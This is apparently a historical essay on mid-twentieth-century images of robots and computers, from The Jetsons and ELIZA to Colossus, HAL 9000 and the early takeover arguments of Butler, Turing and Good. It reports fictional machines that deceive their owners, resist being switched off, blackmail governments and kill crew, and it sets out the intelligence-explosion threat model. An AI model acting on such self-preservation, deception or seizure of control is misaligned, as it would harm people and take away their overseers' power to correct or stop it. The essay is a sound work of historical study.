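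In the first episode of The Jetsons, "Rosey the Robot", the machine that makes the family's meals has broken down and Jane is worn out from pressing buttons. Her mother tells her about an agency that lends robot maids for a free one-day trial. The salesman shows Jane a prim British model and a French one, which he admires for having its engine at the rear, but the family cannot afford either. He warns her that Rosey, an old demonstration model, is homely. Rosey retorts that she is smart and sticks out a metal tongue at him, and Jane takes her home.

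Rosey, the robot maid in *The Jetsons*, plays ball with Elroy, does Judy's homework and makes dinner out of leftovers. George's boss, Mr Spacely, has invited himself to dinner. George wants a raise, so he tries to hide Rosey, but she comes out to light Spacely's cigar. Spacely accuses George of having a second job. Rosey tells Spacely it is bad manners to leave before dessert and puts a pineapple upside-down cake on his head. Spacely fires George, and Rosey leaves because the family can no longer pay for her. "See you all in the junkyard," she says (Gardner, 2022, *We, Robots! (Part 9)*). On his way home Spacely tastes the cake and changes his mind, and George fetches Rosey back from a bus stop.

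Rosey arrives as a second-rate servant, but by the end the Jetsons want her rather than a better maid, so she has become a companion as well. Another episode, "The Coming of Astro", splits the two roles between a robot dog and a real one. Elroy brings home a stray, and George buys 'Lectronimo, a nuclear-powered robot dog that wins every contest between them. 'Lectronimo is built to chase anyone who wears a mask, so when a burglar breaks in and puts his mask on George, the robot chases George out of the house. The real dog runs away in terror, collides with the burglar and knocks him out. The family keeps the real dog and gives 'Lectronimo to the police.

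Rosey is much less prominent in the original series than her fame suggests. Gardner counts only one other first-season episode with her in it, "Rosey's Boyfriend", though she also appears regularly in the closing credits. In that episode she falls in love with Mack, a robot the building's superintendent made from spare parts. Mack becomes too lovesick to install a dishwasher in the right place, so the superintendent switches him off. Rosey then loses interest in her work until Elroy turns Mack back on and lets the pair talk by videophone.

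Most people probably came to know Rosey later. Smithsonian magazine's *50 Years of the Jetsons* (2012) says that American children watched the same 24 episodes on Saturday mornings for two decades, and the makers of the 1985 revival gave her a much larger part. The original run was only a modest success. Its advertisers wanted an adult audience, and according to the blog post *Jetsons* (2017), one agency's contract required at least 15 million adults for each average minute of commercials. The show missed that target. Smithsonian magazine gives more weight to colour as an explanation, because the show was drawn for colour television and fewer than 3% of American households had a colour set. Whichever explanation is right, Rosey is weak evidence of what the public expected from machines in 1962.

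The characters in The Jetsons work very little, and their complaints about overwork are a running joke. Smithsonian magazine's *Recapping “The Jetsons”* puts George's workday at three hours, while The Conversation (2023) says he works one hour a day, two days a week. Smithsonian magazine's *Automating Hard or Hardly Automating?* recounts an episode about military service in which George complains that he worked for two full hours the day before, and Jane asks whether his boss thinks he is running a sweatshop. The writers never settled on a figure, but they were joking about a forecast that many people took seriously, that automation would greatly shorten the working week.

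The same series has a robot villain. In "Uniblab", broadcast on 25 November 1962, Spacely spends five billion dollars on an office robot and gives it the supervisor's job that George was expecting. Uniblab agrees with everything Spacely says, three times over. When Spacely is away, it runs crooked card games and has employees who cross it thrown out through the rubbish chute. It coaxes George into insulting Spacely and secretly records him, and George loses his job when it plays back the tape. George's friend Henry then spikes the robot's oil. Uniblab turns up drunk before the board of directors, pours coffee over them and invites them to play roulette.

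Smithsonian magazine's *The Episode Where George Jetson Rages Against the Machine* calls this perhaps the darkest episode, because it told children that a machine might one day replace them. Besides taking a job, Uniblab watches people, deceives them and decides who stays employed, which amounts to a machine takeover of one office. The episode remains a comedy because a human owner appointed the robot and can dismiss it. Children who watched *The Jetsons* therefore saw a hostile machine as well as a friendly one, with two rogue-robot plots about Uniblab and two appearances by Rosey.

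### Tortoises, a kitchen and a program

Real machines of the period were also easy to think of as pets, maids or friends. The first were two small robots called Elmer and Elsie, which the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built in Bristol in 1948 and 1949. People called them tortoises because of their domed shells.

Each of Walter's tortoises had three wheels, two motors, a light sensor, a touch sensor and two vacuum tubes connecting the sensors to the motors. One motor drove the front wheel, and the other turned both the wheel and the light sensor. In the dark, the steering motor ran continuously, so the machine looped across the floor while the sensor swept the room. When the sensor caught a moderate light, the steering stopped and the tortoise headed towards it. A very bright light started the steering again, and the tortoise veered away. If the shell hit something, the tortoise alternated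 rapidly between pushing and turning until it got round the obstacle. As the battery ran down, the circuit became less sensitive, and bright light no longer repelled the machine. Walter put a bright lamp in a hutch with a charger, so a tortoise with a low battery would drive in and recharge.

Walter described the machines in the language of zoology, giving them a mock-Latin species name, *Machina speculatrix*, and writing of their hunger and curiosity. Each also carried a small lamp that went out when the steering stopped. In front of a mirror, the tortoise was attracted to its own reflected light, but this attraction switched off the lamp. With the light gone, the attraction ended and the lamp came back on, so the machine flickered and jigged. Walter remarked, half joking, that people might accept this behaviour in an animal as evidence of some self-awareness. His serious point was that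 a very simple circuit could produce behaviour that looked purposeful. The animal language made that point vivid and let newspapers present brain research as a household pet. The tortoises belonged to cybernetics rather than AI, and Searson (2022), in *The computer got it wrong*, lists them among that field's landmarks.

The idea of the robot maid came partly from appliance companies. At the American National Exhibition in Moscow in 1959, RCA Whirlpool showed a "Miracle Kitchen" in which a floor cleaner came out of its cupboard and a dishwasher rolled to the table to collect the plates. Neither machine was autonomous, and one of the kitchen's designers later said that a person behind a one-way mirror steered them by remote control. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who toured the exhibition with Vice-President Richard Nixon, asked whether the Americans also had a machine that put food into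 people's mouths and pushed it down.

That September, three years before Rosey appeared, the newspaper comic strip "Closer Than We Think" showed a "mechanical maid" that would glide to the table with the china and take away the dirty dishes. Smithsonian magazine's *Recapping ‘The Jetsons’: Episode 08* traces the idea to Sundberg-Ferar, an industrial design firm that had also worked on the Whirlpool kitchen.

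People did treat one real program, ELIZA, as a confidant. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, which had its own AI laboratory, published it in January 1966. ELIZA held typed conversations by looking for keywords and rearranging the user's words. In its best-known form, it imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects the patient's statements back. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without seeming stupid.

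In the conversation he published, the user types, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The program handles the sentence in several steps:

1. It finds no keyword before the comma, so it drops "Well".
2. It swaps the pronouns, so that "my" becomes "your" and "me" becomes "you".
3. It treats "my" as a keyword and looks up the pattern that goes with it, which picks out everything after "your".
4. It applies a rule that prints "your" followed by those words, and the reply is "Your boyfriend made you come here".
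5. It saves the phrase for later use.

Much later in the conversation, the user types only "Bullies". ELIZA has no rule for that word, so it uses a phrase it saved earlier and asks whether this has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The question seems perceptive, as if the program had remembered something painful and connected it to what she just typed.

Weizenbaum hoped that explaining ELIZA would dispel its magic, but he found some users very hard to convince that they were not talking to a person. In a book ten years later, he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. When he suggested recording people's conversations with it, they accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. Some psychiatrists proposed using similar programs to treat patients in understaffed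 hospitals. These reactions disturbed Weizenbaum, who became one of the field's sharpest critics. His stories are anecdotes, and nobody measured how common such reactions were, but they show that people would confide in a machine without much intelligence.

### Did the founders promise companions?

The best-known forecasts by Simon, Minsky and McCarthy concern chess, theorems, management and general intelligence, not household servants or companions. In a 1961 lecture at MIT, McCarthy suggested that ordinary people might use computing as a public utility, like the telephone. In 1970 he wrote about home terminals on which people could read, shop and look things up. These were good predictions, but they lacked the popular appeal of robot characters.

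Simon's economic argument implied that a robot maid would come late. He expected people to keep their advantage over machines longest in work that needs flexible use of the eyes, hands and legs, as much housework does. Shakey, the most advanced mobile robot of the 1960s, would have been useless in a kitchen, which supports his argument.

There are a few partial exceptions. In the *Life* forecast that Minsky disowned, the machine could tell a joke. In Edinburgh, the AI researcher Donald Michie named his laboratory's robot Freddy, short for a long phrase beginning "Friendly Robot for Education, Discussion and Entertainment". The name was partly a joke, and the robot's main achievement was assembling wooden models. McCarthy was later hostile to the idea of robot companions, arguing in the 1990s that people should not give robots human-like emotions because they would then feel obliged to treat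 the robots as persons.

One of the founders of AI may well have promised a household robot in a newspaper interview, but where the origins of the image are known, they mostly lie elsewhere. Asimov and Tezuka wrote for magazine readers. Film studios built Robby, and an appliance maker built the Moscow kitchen. Jean Vander Pyl based Rosey's voice on the maid in the television comedy *Hazel*, and Marx Toys had signed a deal to make Rosey toys. According to Smithsonian magazine, the artists who drew *The Jetsons* also consulted popular books of predictions, so they drew on forecasters as well as other entertainers. The founders were making their optimistic predictions in the same years that the cheerful Rosey appeared, but different people created her, with different aims.

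### Servants and slaves

Critics object that the cheerful robot servant reflected old ideas about who should serve whom. The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour, and Clarke writes that the Second Law makes robots "slaves to humans". Some writers of the period used the word "slave" openly. In "Runaround", a character explains that the manufacturer reassured the public by building "good, healthy slave complexes" into its early robots.

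The plainest example is an article in the January 1957 issue of *Mechanix Illustrated*, titled "You'll Own 'Slaves' by 1965". Its author, Otto Binder, reminded readers that Lincoln had freed the slaves, then announced that "by 1965, slavery will be back!" He meant robots that would dress their owners, comb their hair and serve their meals. The joke is written for a reader who pictures himself as the owner. The Montgomery bus boycott had ended in December 1956, and many Black Americans could still remember grandparents who had been slaves.

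The connection with race was sometimes explicit. In 1930 the Westinghouse company exhibited a robot in the form of a Black farmhand and called it Rastus, a stock name from minstrel shows. The link was less direct by 1962, when about a third of employed Black women in the United States worked in other people's homes, yet *The Jetsons* had no Black characters. The Oman Observer's *The Jetsons, now 60 years old, is iconic. That’s a problem* (2022) calls the show "unbearably white" and says that it reinforced traditional gender roles. The robot maids are female, the robot supervisor is not, and the joke about the French model's engine is about a woman's body. Machines do nearly all the housework in the Jetsons' home, and Jane still does the rest.

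One reply is that a machine that feels nothing cannot be a slave in any sense that matters, and that if robots take over degrading work, human servants no longer have to do it. Asimov argued along these lines, believing that machines would free people for more creative work. If the robot really has no feelings, this is a good answer to the charge that owning it would be wrong. It does not answer the criticism that these stories taught audiences to enjoy having a devoted inferior, and it leaves open how the former servants would earn a living. *Hazel* made a joke of that last problem four days after *The Jetsons* began, in an episode where the maid has a nightmare that Robby the Robot has replaced her.

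Defenders can also point out that the stories often side with the servant. Rosey is cleverer than the salesman and braver than George, and she humiliates the boss. In "Robbie", New York bans robots from the streets between sunset and sunrise. The rule resembles those of American "sundown towns", which barred Black people after dark, and Asimov presents it as prejudice. Binder had earlier written a series about Adam Link, a gentle robot wrongly accused of murder. This defense is only partly convincing, because the outspoken and loyal maid was already a familiar comic figure, and Rosey uses her freedom to resign for the family's sake.

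Some philosophers of the time took the robot's interests seriously. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) describes a 1960 volume in which Michael Scriven imagined societies for the prevention of cruelty to robots. In 1964 Hilary Putnam wrote that the "civil rights of robots" might become a real problem much faster than anyone expected. Putnam was mainly interested in what robots could teach people about human minds, and neither man thought that existing machines could suffer. In the same 1960 volume, Wiener set aside the machine's welfare and asked whether slavery is effective. He observed that the more intelligent a slave is, the less willing he is to do things his owner's way.

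## Hostile machines in fiction, the press and public opinion

Wiener's unwilling slave had a long history in fiction, since the play that introduced the word "robot" is about a slave revolt. Science fiction and films from 1950 to 1970 featured plenty of dangerous machines, but the dangers varied and not all were catastrophic.

### Revolt, and protection that smothers

The robots of Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920) are factory workers made of synthetic organic material. They revolt against their owners and kill everyone except one man, whom they spare so that he can rediscover the lost formula for making more robots. Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over* calls the play the prototype for many stories in which inventors lose control of their creations. Czarniawska and Joerges say in *Robotization* that writers took up the play's themes with great enthusiasm in the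 1950s and 1960s.

Asimov designed his Three Laws to rule out this kind of revolt. Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) describes what might go wrong if such rules worked perfectly. It appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction*, the magazine that had published most of Asimov's robot stories. Robots arrive in a small town with a single rule, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Since almost anything can harm someone, they take over the driving, the cooking and even the shaving. They perform brain surgery on people who remain unhappy to make them content. The robots' inventor, who had wanted to end war, tries to destroy the computer that controls them, and fails. The main character, a former robot salesman, is left sitting with his hands folded because he isn't allowed to do anything else.

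The robots in Williamson's story obey their rule and hate nobody, yet they take over, and people permanently lose control of their lives. Three years later, in "The Evitable Conflict", Asimov described a gentler machine takeover that his heroine half welcomed. Both writers saw that a machine could end human freedom by keeping people safe, but they disagreed about how bad that would be.

### Computers that take power

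The threat in fiction could also be a stationary computer. In the film *The Invisible Boy* (1957), which brought back Robby the Robot, a scientist discovers that his computer has spent years manipulating the people who improve it, so that each change makes it more powerful. It hypnotises his son, takes control of Robby and plans to dominate the world from a satellite. The computer fails partly because Robby refuses an order to hurt the boy.

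Several writers imagined computers that became conscious on their own. A chronology from Aberystwyth University includes Philip K. Dick's novel *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960), in which a computer develops consciousness. In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", which *Playboy* published in January 1964, the world's telephone network becomes conscious. Such a computer could also be friendly. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1965 to 1966), which the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction puts beside Clarke's story, a computer named Mike befriends a repairman and helps the moon's colonists win their independence.

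The British writer D. F. Jones gave the fullest account of a computer seizing power in his novel *Colossus* (1966). The American president hands control of the country's nuclear missiles to a computer that cannot panic or lose its temper. Its designers seal it inside a mountain to keep enemies from tampering with it, but this also prevents them from switching it off. Colossus detects a similar machine in the Soviet Union and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines fire missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus, which was built to prevent war, then announces that it will run the world and abolish war.

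Jones published a story about an off switch that nobody could use, four years before *Life* attributed the same worry to Minsky. A film version followed in 1970.

In Stanisław Lem's *The Investigation*, parliaments lose power to their strategy computers more slowly, through competition between two rival powers rather than a single foolish decision to hand over the missiles. The computers do not need to want anything. Lem's version is therefore harder to dismiss than Jones's, because a reader who doubts that a computer could ever want power can still believe in an arms race.

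### HAL and his adviser

One of the founders of AI helped with Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which opened in Washington on 2 April 1968 and featured the most famous dangerous computer of the period. The computer, HAL 9000, runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. It talks, plays chess and supposedly never makes mistakes. HAL reports that a part is about to fail, but the two astronauts who are awake can find nothing wrong with it. They shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, which reads their lips through the window. HAL then kills one of them outside the ship and three hibernating crew members, and refuses to let the other astronaut back in. He forces his way through an airlock and disconnects HAL's higher functions piece by piece while it pleads with him to stop.

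Minsky was one of several technical advisers on the film. He told Kubrick what such a computer might be able to do and which problems researchers would have to solve to build it. HAL's reasoning extended the kind of research Minsky favoured, and the film appeared a year after he predicted that most of the problem of AI would be solved within a generation. His work on it also suited MIT, whose computer scientists were publicising their vision of the future. But Minsky advised on how a machine might see and reason, while Kubrick and his co-writer, Arthur C. Clarke, decided the story, including whether HAL would kill anyone.

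Kubrick told *Playboy* in 1968 that he was "not hostile toward machines at all". He expected people to share the planet one day with machines much more intelligent than themselves, and he thought this could enrich society if people managed the relationship well. Critics have nonetheless often taken HAL as a sign that the filmmakers were hostile to computers. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* lists *2001* among films that showed frightening relationships between people and technology, along with *Colossus* and the nuclear-war films *Fail-Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove*.

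The plot gives Kubrick some support. Late in HAL's part of the film, a recorded message reveals that HAL knew the real purpose of the voyage and the two waking astronauts did not. In Clarke's novel, published the same year, HAL's designers had built it to give accurate information, and officials then ordered it to keep a secret from the men it worked with. This conflict caused its first errors. When the astronauts planned to disconnect it, HAL treated this as a threat to its life and to the mission, and defended both. On this account, the officials are to blame for giving HAL two demands that it could not satisfy together.

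This defence of machines is weaker than it looks. Mismanaging HAL leads to four deaths, rather than the wrong answers an ordinary computer would produce, because HAL can plan, runs the life support and resists being turned off. The film can warn about bad management and also about building a machine that makes bad management so dangerous. The audience also saw only the film, which leaves out most of Clarke's explanation.

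However, *2001* falls short of a catastrophe scenario, because HAL controls only one ship, endangers nobody on Earth and is successfully disconnected. The film still shows that by 1968 Minsky knew at first hand that audiences could imagine an intelligent machine turning on its crew, so ignorance of the idea can't explain why the founders wrote so little about it.

### How common were the hostile machines?

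These examples refute the claim that popular culture ignored catastrophe, but they are weak evidence of how common the theme was. Hostile machines are as easy to list as the friendly ones in the previous section.

*Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (Ascher, 1962) is the best survey from the time. Marcia Ascher taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College and wrote for *Computers and Automation*, the trade magazine that Edmund Berkeley edited. She sorted nearly thirty stories by theme. She traced the theme of a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its maker from Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) through an 1890s story about a chess machine that strangles its inventor after losing, but it no longer seemed to be a major theme. She also found stories in which humanity destroys itself by misusing technology. In one, the United Nations asks a computer to describe the world in the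 year 2200. The computer replies "One world under God", and further questions reveal that this is because people are extinct.

Ascher judged that these two pessimistic themes together did not make up a majority of the stories, and that more were about people who relied on computers too much or used them badly. In Asimov's "The Feeling of Power", everyone has forgotten how to do arithmetic. When a technician works out how to multiply on paper, the generals realise they can put men in missiles instead of expensive computers. Ascher took such stories as reminders that people remain responsible for what computers do.

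One story Ascher described closely resembles later arguments that machines could cause catastrophe. In "The Maker of Computing Machines", an inventor builds a series of computers that want to reach goals, can tell whether they are succeeding, and can change their goals or pursue them indirectly. The computers invent terrible weapons and will probably soon break through the wall around them. The inventor realizes that his next series will also need the goal of benevolence. He sees no need to destroy the current series, because the machines are about to destroy themselves. Ascher called the story an allegory and classified it under the misuse of technology.

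Her survey has important limits because she reported impressions rather than numbers and left out robots, the traditional rebels. But she quoted the editor Groff Conklin, who thought Asimov's Laws had made the obedient robot much more common because so many other writers adopted them. If he was right, including robots might not have changed her conclusion much. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) and *Navigating AI Portrayal in Speculative Fiction (1950-2015)* (Beentjes, 2023) have since used computational methods to study such fiction. For the 1950s and 1960s, though, a simple ratio of friendly to hostile robots would depend heavily on how one classified the awkward cases. *The Jetsons* alone has Rosey, Uniblab and a robot dog that attacks its owner by mistake.

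Even a perfect count would be a poor guide to what people expected, because stories need conflict. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018) points out that an AI far more intelligent than people is hard to write about, since it could always outthink them. Writers therefore give it a weakness or make it new and inexperienced, as in the film of *Colossus*. A benevolent one is no easier to write about, because everything works and there is no conflict. Fiction therefore overrepresents machines that are dangerous but beatable, whatever the writers believe.

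The stories also reached audiences of very different sizes. Ascher thought the most widely read story in her survey was probably "Alicia Marches on Washington", because it appeared in *The Saturday Evening Post*. It is a comedy about a woman who tries to return $86.16 that the tax office refunded by mistake. She insists on seeing the person in charge, who turns out to be a computer that tells her, "We do not make mistakes."

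### Electronic brains in the newspapers

Journalists called computers "electronic brains" from the start, and some scientists immediately disliked the phrase. In November 1946 the physicist Douglas Hartree complained in a letter to *The Times* of London that it was misleading. C. Dianne Martin used newspapers and opinion polls to argue that journalists were to blame for the inflated image of computers. According to *Imagining the thinking machine*, she found that much of the public in the 1950s and early 1960s had come to see computers as smarter than people, unlimited, mysterious and frightening. This image weakened somewhat in the early 1970s, when ordinary workers began to use computers, but it never quite disappeared, especially in its negative forms.

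The perceptron, however, is a good example of how an exaggeration could start with the people responsible for a machine. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed it with money from the US Navy. A simple perceptron works like this:

1. Light-sensitive cells look at a card and each sends a signal if it detects a mark.
2. The machine multiplies each signal by a number, called a weight, and adds up the results.
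3. If the total is above a threshold, it answers "right", and otherwise it answers "left".
4. When the answer is wrong, the machine slightly changes the weights of the cells that were active, so that the same card is more likely to get the correct answer next time.

In July 1958 the Navy showed reporters a simulation of the perceptron on a large IBM computer. After about fifty attempts, it could tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right. *The New York Times* reported the next day that the Navy expected the finished machine to walk, talk, see, write, "reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". An Oklahoma newspaper went further with the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". Rosenblatt quoted the headline with some pain in a book four years later, because he thought such coverage had damaged the work's scientific reputation.

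The *Times* report contains most of the elements of a takeover story, including a machine that learns, knows it exists and can make copies of itself, but it presented them as achievements to look forward to. The Oklahoma headline did use the language of fear, though "Frankenstein" was also an easy way to sell newspapers. The word may reflect what editors found exciting more than what they thought was likely.

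Other popular writing was calmer. *Computers*, a 1962 book for general readers, says that electronic "brains" are "taking over" chores, from working out parking fees to timing missile launches. A local newspaper that Ascher quoted mentioned the "uneasy feelings" of readers who thought machines might one day take over the world, but reassured them that "one can always pull out the plug". By 1965 some journalists were correcting the earlier excitement. Time's *The Cybernated Generation* reported that most scientists thought people had made too much of the resemblance between computers and brains, and quoted a computer executive who put the machine at about the level of an amoeba.

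*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) contains the only count of newspaper coverage that spans most of the period. Its main study uses full articles from *The New York Times* from 1986 to 2016. For 1956 to 1986, only the short abstracts in the newspaper's archive were available. The paper counts 247 abstracts that mention robots, about eight a year, and 40 that mention AI. The first of the 40 dates from 1977, more than twenty years after the Dartmouth proposal.

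Fast and Horvitz thought there was too little material to measure hope and fear, so they labelled each abstract with its topics by hand. In the 1950s, "robot" mostly meant a weapon, as in a report that called the guided missile "the almost human robot of the skies". In the 1960s and 1970s, it usually meant a spacecraft. They do not list fear of losing control among the themes for these years.

The newspaper's readers did hear about thinking machines, but journalists used other words, such as "computer", "automation" and "electronic brain". The perceptron report of 1958 cannot be among the 40 abstracts on AI, although it is the kind of article the count should include. Fast and Horvitz also date the first article expressing worry about AI and jobs to the early 1980s, yet Americans argued about automation and unemployment all through the 1960s. The count is therefore weak evidence about what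 readers feared, although it is good evidence that the phrase "artificial intelligence" was not yet familiar to them.

### What the public told interviewers

The best evidence on public opinion is a survey from May 1963, when very few Americans had ever seen a computer. Interviewers spoke in person to 3,000 people chosen to represent the American public. Robert Lee, a sociologist who studied public attitudes for IBM, described the results in Datamation in December 1966 and published a fuller account in 1970.

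The interviewers asked people to react to a series of statements, 17 of which are reprinted in *A study of attitudes about computers among faculty of three community colleges* (Agnir, 1989). Some were favourable, for example that the machines would bring a better way of life for the average man or were very important to the space programme. Unfavourable statements included that "electronic brain machines" were "kind of strange and frightening", that the individual would not count for much any more, and that the machines might someday "be running our lives for us".

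Lee found two attitudes behind the answers. Most people thought of the computer as a useful tool that would help business, science and space travel. There was also an undercurrent of unease about what he called the "awesome thinking machine", a superbrain that worked on its own and could solve problems beyond ordinary people's understanding. The two attitudes were independent, so people who welcomed computers as tools were no more or less likely to be uneasy about them. It is therefore misleading to ask whether the public of the 1960s was optimistic or afraid, because the same person could be both.

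Lee also analyzed the answers closely to find the source of the unease. They pointed to the idea that a machine could think, rather than to automation, which he expected readers to blame. People felt that this idea downgraded human beings. Lee compared the shock to the ones Copernicus, Darwin and Freud had caused by making humanity seem less special.

When Simon announced that there were now machines that think, he was offering as good news the idea that Lee's subjects found hardest to accept. But their discomfort was wounded pride, which is different from fear of takeover. Of the survey's 17 statements, only the one about machines "running our lives" comes close to takeover, and none mentions human extinction, so the survey could not have measured how many people were afraid of it.

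Another reason for caution is that Lee worked for a company that sold computers and described the belief in thinking machines as a misconception that the industry ought to correct. His article in Datamation also gives the findings without percentages, so it explains what the unease was about but not how widespread it was.

The people who knew computers best were the least uneasy about them. Among college-educated people without technical training, Lee found less unease in those who had indirect contact with computers through work or friends. People who used the machines directly felt almost none. The psychologist Ulric Neisser also found very little anxiety among about 60 users of a shared computer at MIT, who hardly ever talked about the machine as if it were a person.

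If familiarity removes the fear of thinking machines, it may help explain why the founders, who worked with computers every day, seldom expressed that fear. The causation could partly run the other way, since people who dislike computers tend to avoid working with them. People could learn from daily work with a 1963 computer that it was harmless, but they could not learn what a much more intelligent machine would do. Lee doubted that existing users' comfort would extend to the public once programs could adapt and hold a conversation.

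## Scientists who foresaw machine takeover, and what their arguments lacked

People can feel uneasy about thinking machines, as many of Lee's respondents did, without having any argument that the machines are dangerous. The modern case for catastrophe is an argument, and it makes six claims:

1. Machines can become more intelligent than people.
2. They can then improve themselves or design better machines, so the gap could grow quickly.
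3. High ability does not give a machine good aims.
4. People might be unable to stop a machine whose aims were bad.
5. People could therefore lose control for good.
6. Work on safeguards should start before such machines exist.

The founders' silence would need little further explanation if nobody had thought of these claims by 1970. Muehlhauser tried to trace the origin of each idea in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline he made in 2012. It runs to 1993, and eight of its 13 entries date from 1970 or earlier. He calls the timeline incomplete. He was also looking for early versions of modern ideas, which makes it easy to read more into an old text than its author meant.

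### Butler and von Neumann

On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter called "Darwin among the Machines". Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who had recently read *The Origin of Species*, wrote it under a false name. He argued that machines were developing much faster than animals or plants had, and that people kept giving them more power to regulate themselves. He believed humans were creating their own successors, and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

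*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces how Butler and later writers developed this idea. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly for as long as they needed people to feed and repair them, and he thought people might be better off. But machines already helped make other machines, and might someday reproduce without human help. He concluded that people should declare "war to the death" on machines at once and destroy every one of them, though he suspected it was already too late.

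Butler wavered on this view. In 1865 he described machines as extensions of the human body that make people more capable. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872) he worried again, this time on economic grounds. People improve machines because they profit from better ones, so a machine can advance like a parasite without wanting anything.

In about 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described to a Cambridge debating society a machine of wheels and bands that could learn from experience and make others like itself. The paper stayed unpublished until 1994, so hardly anyone heard of it. In John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932), machines design their own successors, which leap ahead "overnight". Taylor and Dorin found that takeover was the most prominent theme in early writing about machines that reproduce and evolve. They found that most of these writers thought the process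 inevitable and only Čapek gave much attention to how people might control it.

John von Neumann gave part of this speculation a logical basis. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, he argued that machines above a certain level of complexity can build machines as complicated as themselves, or more so. Below that level, the tools and plans a machine must contain make it more complicated than anything it builds, so each generation is simpler than the last. He imagined a machine with one part that builds whatever a coded description specifies and another that copies the description. Given a description of itself, the machine builds a duplicate and puts a copy of the description inside, so the duplicate can do the same. If someone adds an extra device to the description, the offspring will be more complicated than the parent.

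Von Neumann said in 1949 that above a critical level of complexity, construction could become "explosive", with each machine producing others "of higher potentialities than itself". This is close to the claim that machines can improve themselves without limit. But he was talking about complexity, and did not say that the new machines would outthink people or that anyone should worry about them. In the 1950s he also used the word "singularity" for a point at which technical progress becomes too rapid to follow. Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the term, thought that von Neumann still had normal progress in mind rather than superhuman intellect (*The Coming Technological Singularity*, 1993).

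### Turing's two radio talks

British newspapers began writing about "electronic brains" in 1946, and some of their coverage was lurid. Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* collects examples from the next few years, including a prediction that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". When the public first saw a trial version of a computer Turing had designed, the press found it nearly as frightening as the atom bomb.

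Turing (1951) addressed the public on BBC radio on 15 May, in a talk called *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He said that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He granted that pigs or rats might supersede humanity too, but nobody worries about this because people have lived with them for so long and they have not become much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was much closer, "remote but not astronomically remote". If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

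Turing gave another talk that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. He said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". He argued that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

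Scholars disagree about whether Turing meant it. Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, calls his response to the alarm "gentle mockery", but grants that it had a serious edge. Good evidence supports her reading. Turing introduced the passage about turning off the power as an example of the "irrational arguments" against thinking machines, which people accept because they dislike the idea. The comparison with pigs and rats is plainly a joke, and *Erewhon* is a satire. Turing also liked to joke about the subject. In 1949 he told *The Times* that a sonnet written by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine.

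Others take the remarks at face value. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, calls the May passage a warning. Turing said that the danger "is certainly something which can give us anxiety". He then observed that speakers on this subject usually offer a grain of comfort by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate, and said that he could offer no such comfort. He also gave reasons for expecting a takeover, which suggests that he was not only teasing.

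Both sides have quoted Turing in ways that help their case. Wilks leaves out the references to pigs and rats and the word "remote", then joins what remains. Muehlhauser's timeline ends its quotation just before Turing mentions *Erewhon*. Oxford University Press treats that mention as a sign that the line about pigs and rats is ironic, but the two come from different talks.

Turing was calling it irrational to deny that machines could think out of fear of being surpassed, since disliking a conclusion is no evidence that it is false. The fear itself could still be reasonable. Turing could laugh at people who rejected a forecast because it upset them and still believe the forecast himself, which resolves much of the disagreement. Gonçalves takes roughly this middle position in *Passed the Turing Test* (2024). In his view, Turing "half-seriously" counted machines among the species that might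 rival humanity, and was partly warning people against their own sense of superiority.

Turing probably expected machines to overtake people, and he seems to have minded this less than his listeners did. But he did not discuss what goals the machines would have once they were in control, and he proposed no safeguards. He died in 1954, two years before the Dartmouth workshop.

### Good's explosion

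I. J. Good, who had been a wartime codebreaker with Turing, developed more of the argument than anyone else in the period. He did so over more than a decade, usually in a few sentences within texts on other subjects.

*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is the text of a lecture that Good gave at an IBM research laboratory the previous December. Most of it is about the brain and Rosenblatt's perceptron. But Good wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow in which machines took over every problem of science and technology. The result might be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good wrote that "the important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings." IBM employed both Rochester and Samuel, and the lecture cites Rochester's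 work. A company at the centre of the new field had therefore printed a warning of possible human extermination within three years of the Dartmouth workshop.

His next account was more cheerful. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how the explosion might begin:

1. Engineers build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard.
2. For many times the money, they build one with that of a human baby.
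3. For slightly more, they reach the level of the baby Newton.
4. They educate this machine, teach it how it works and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

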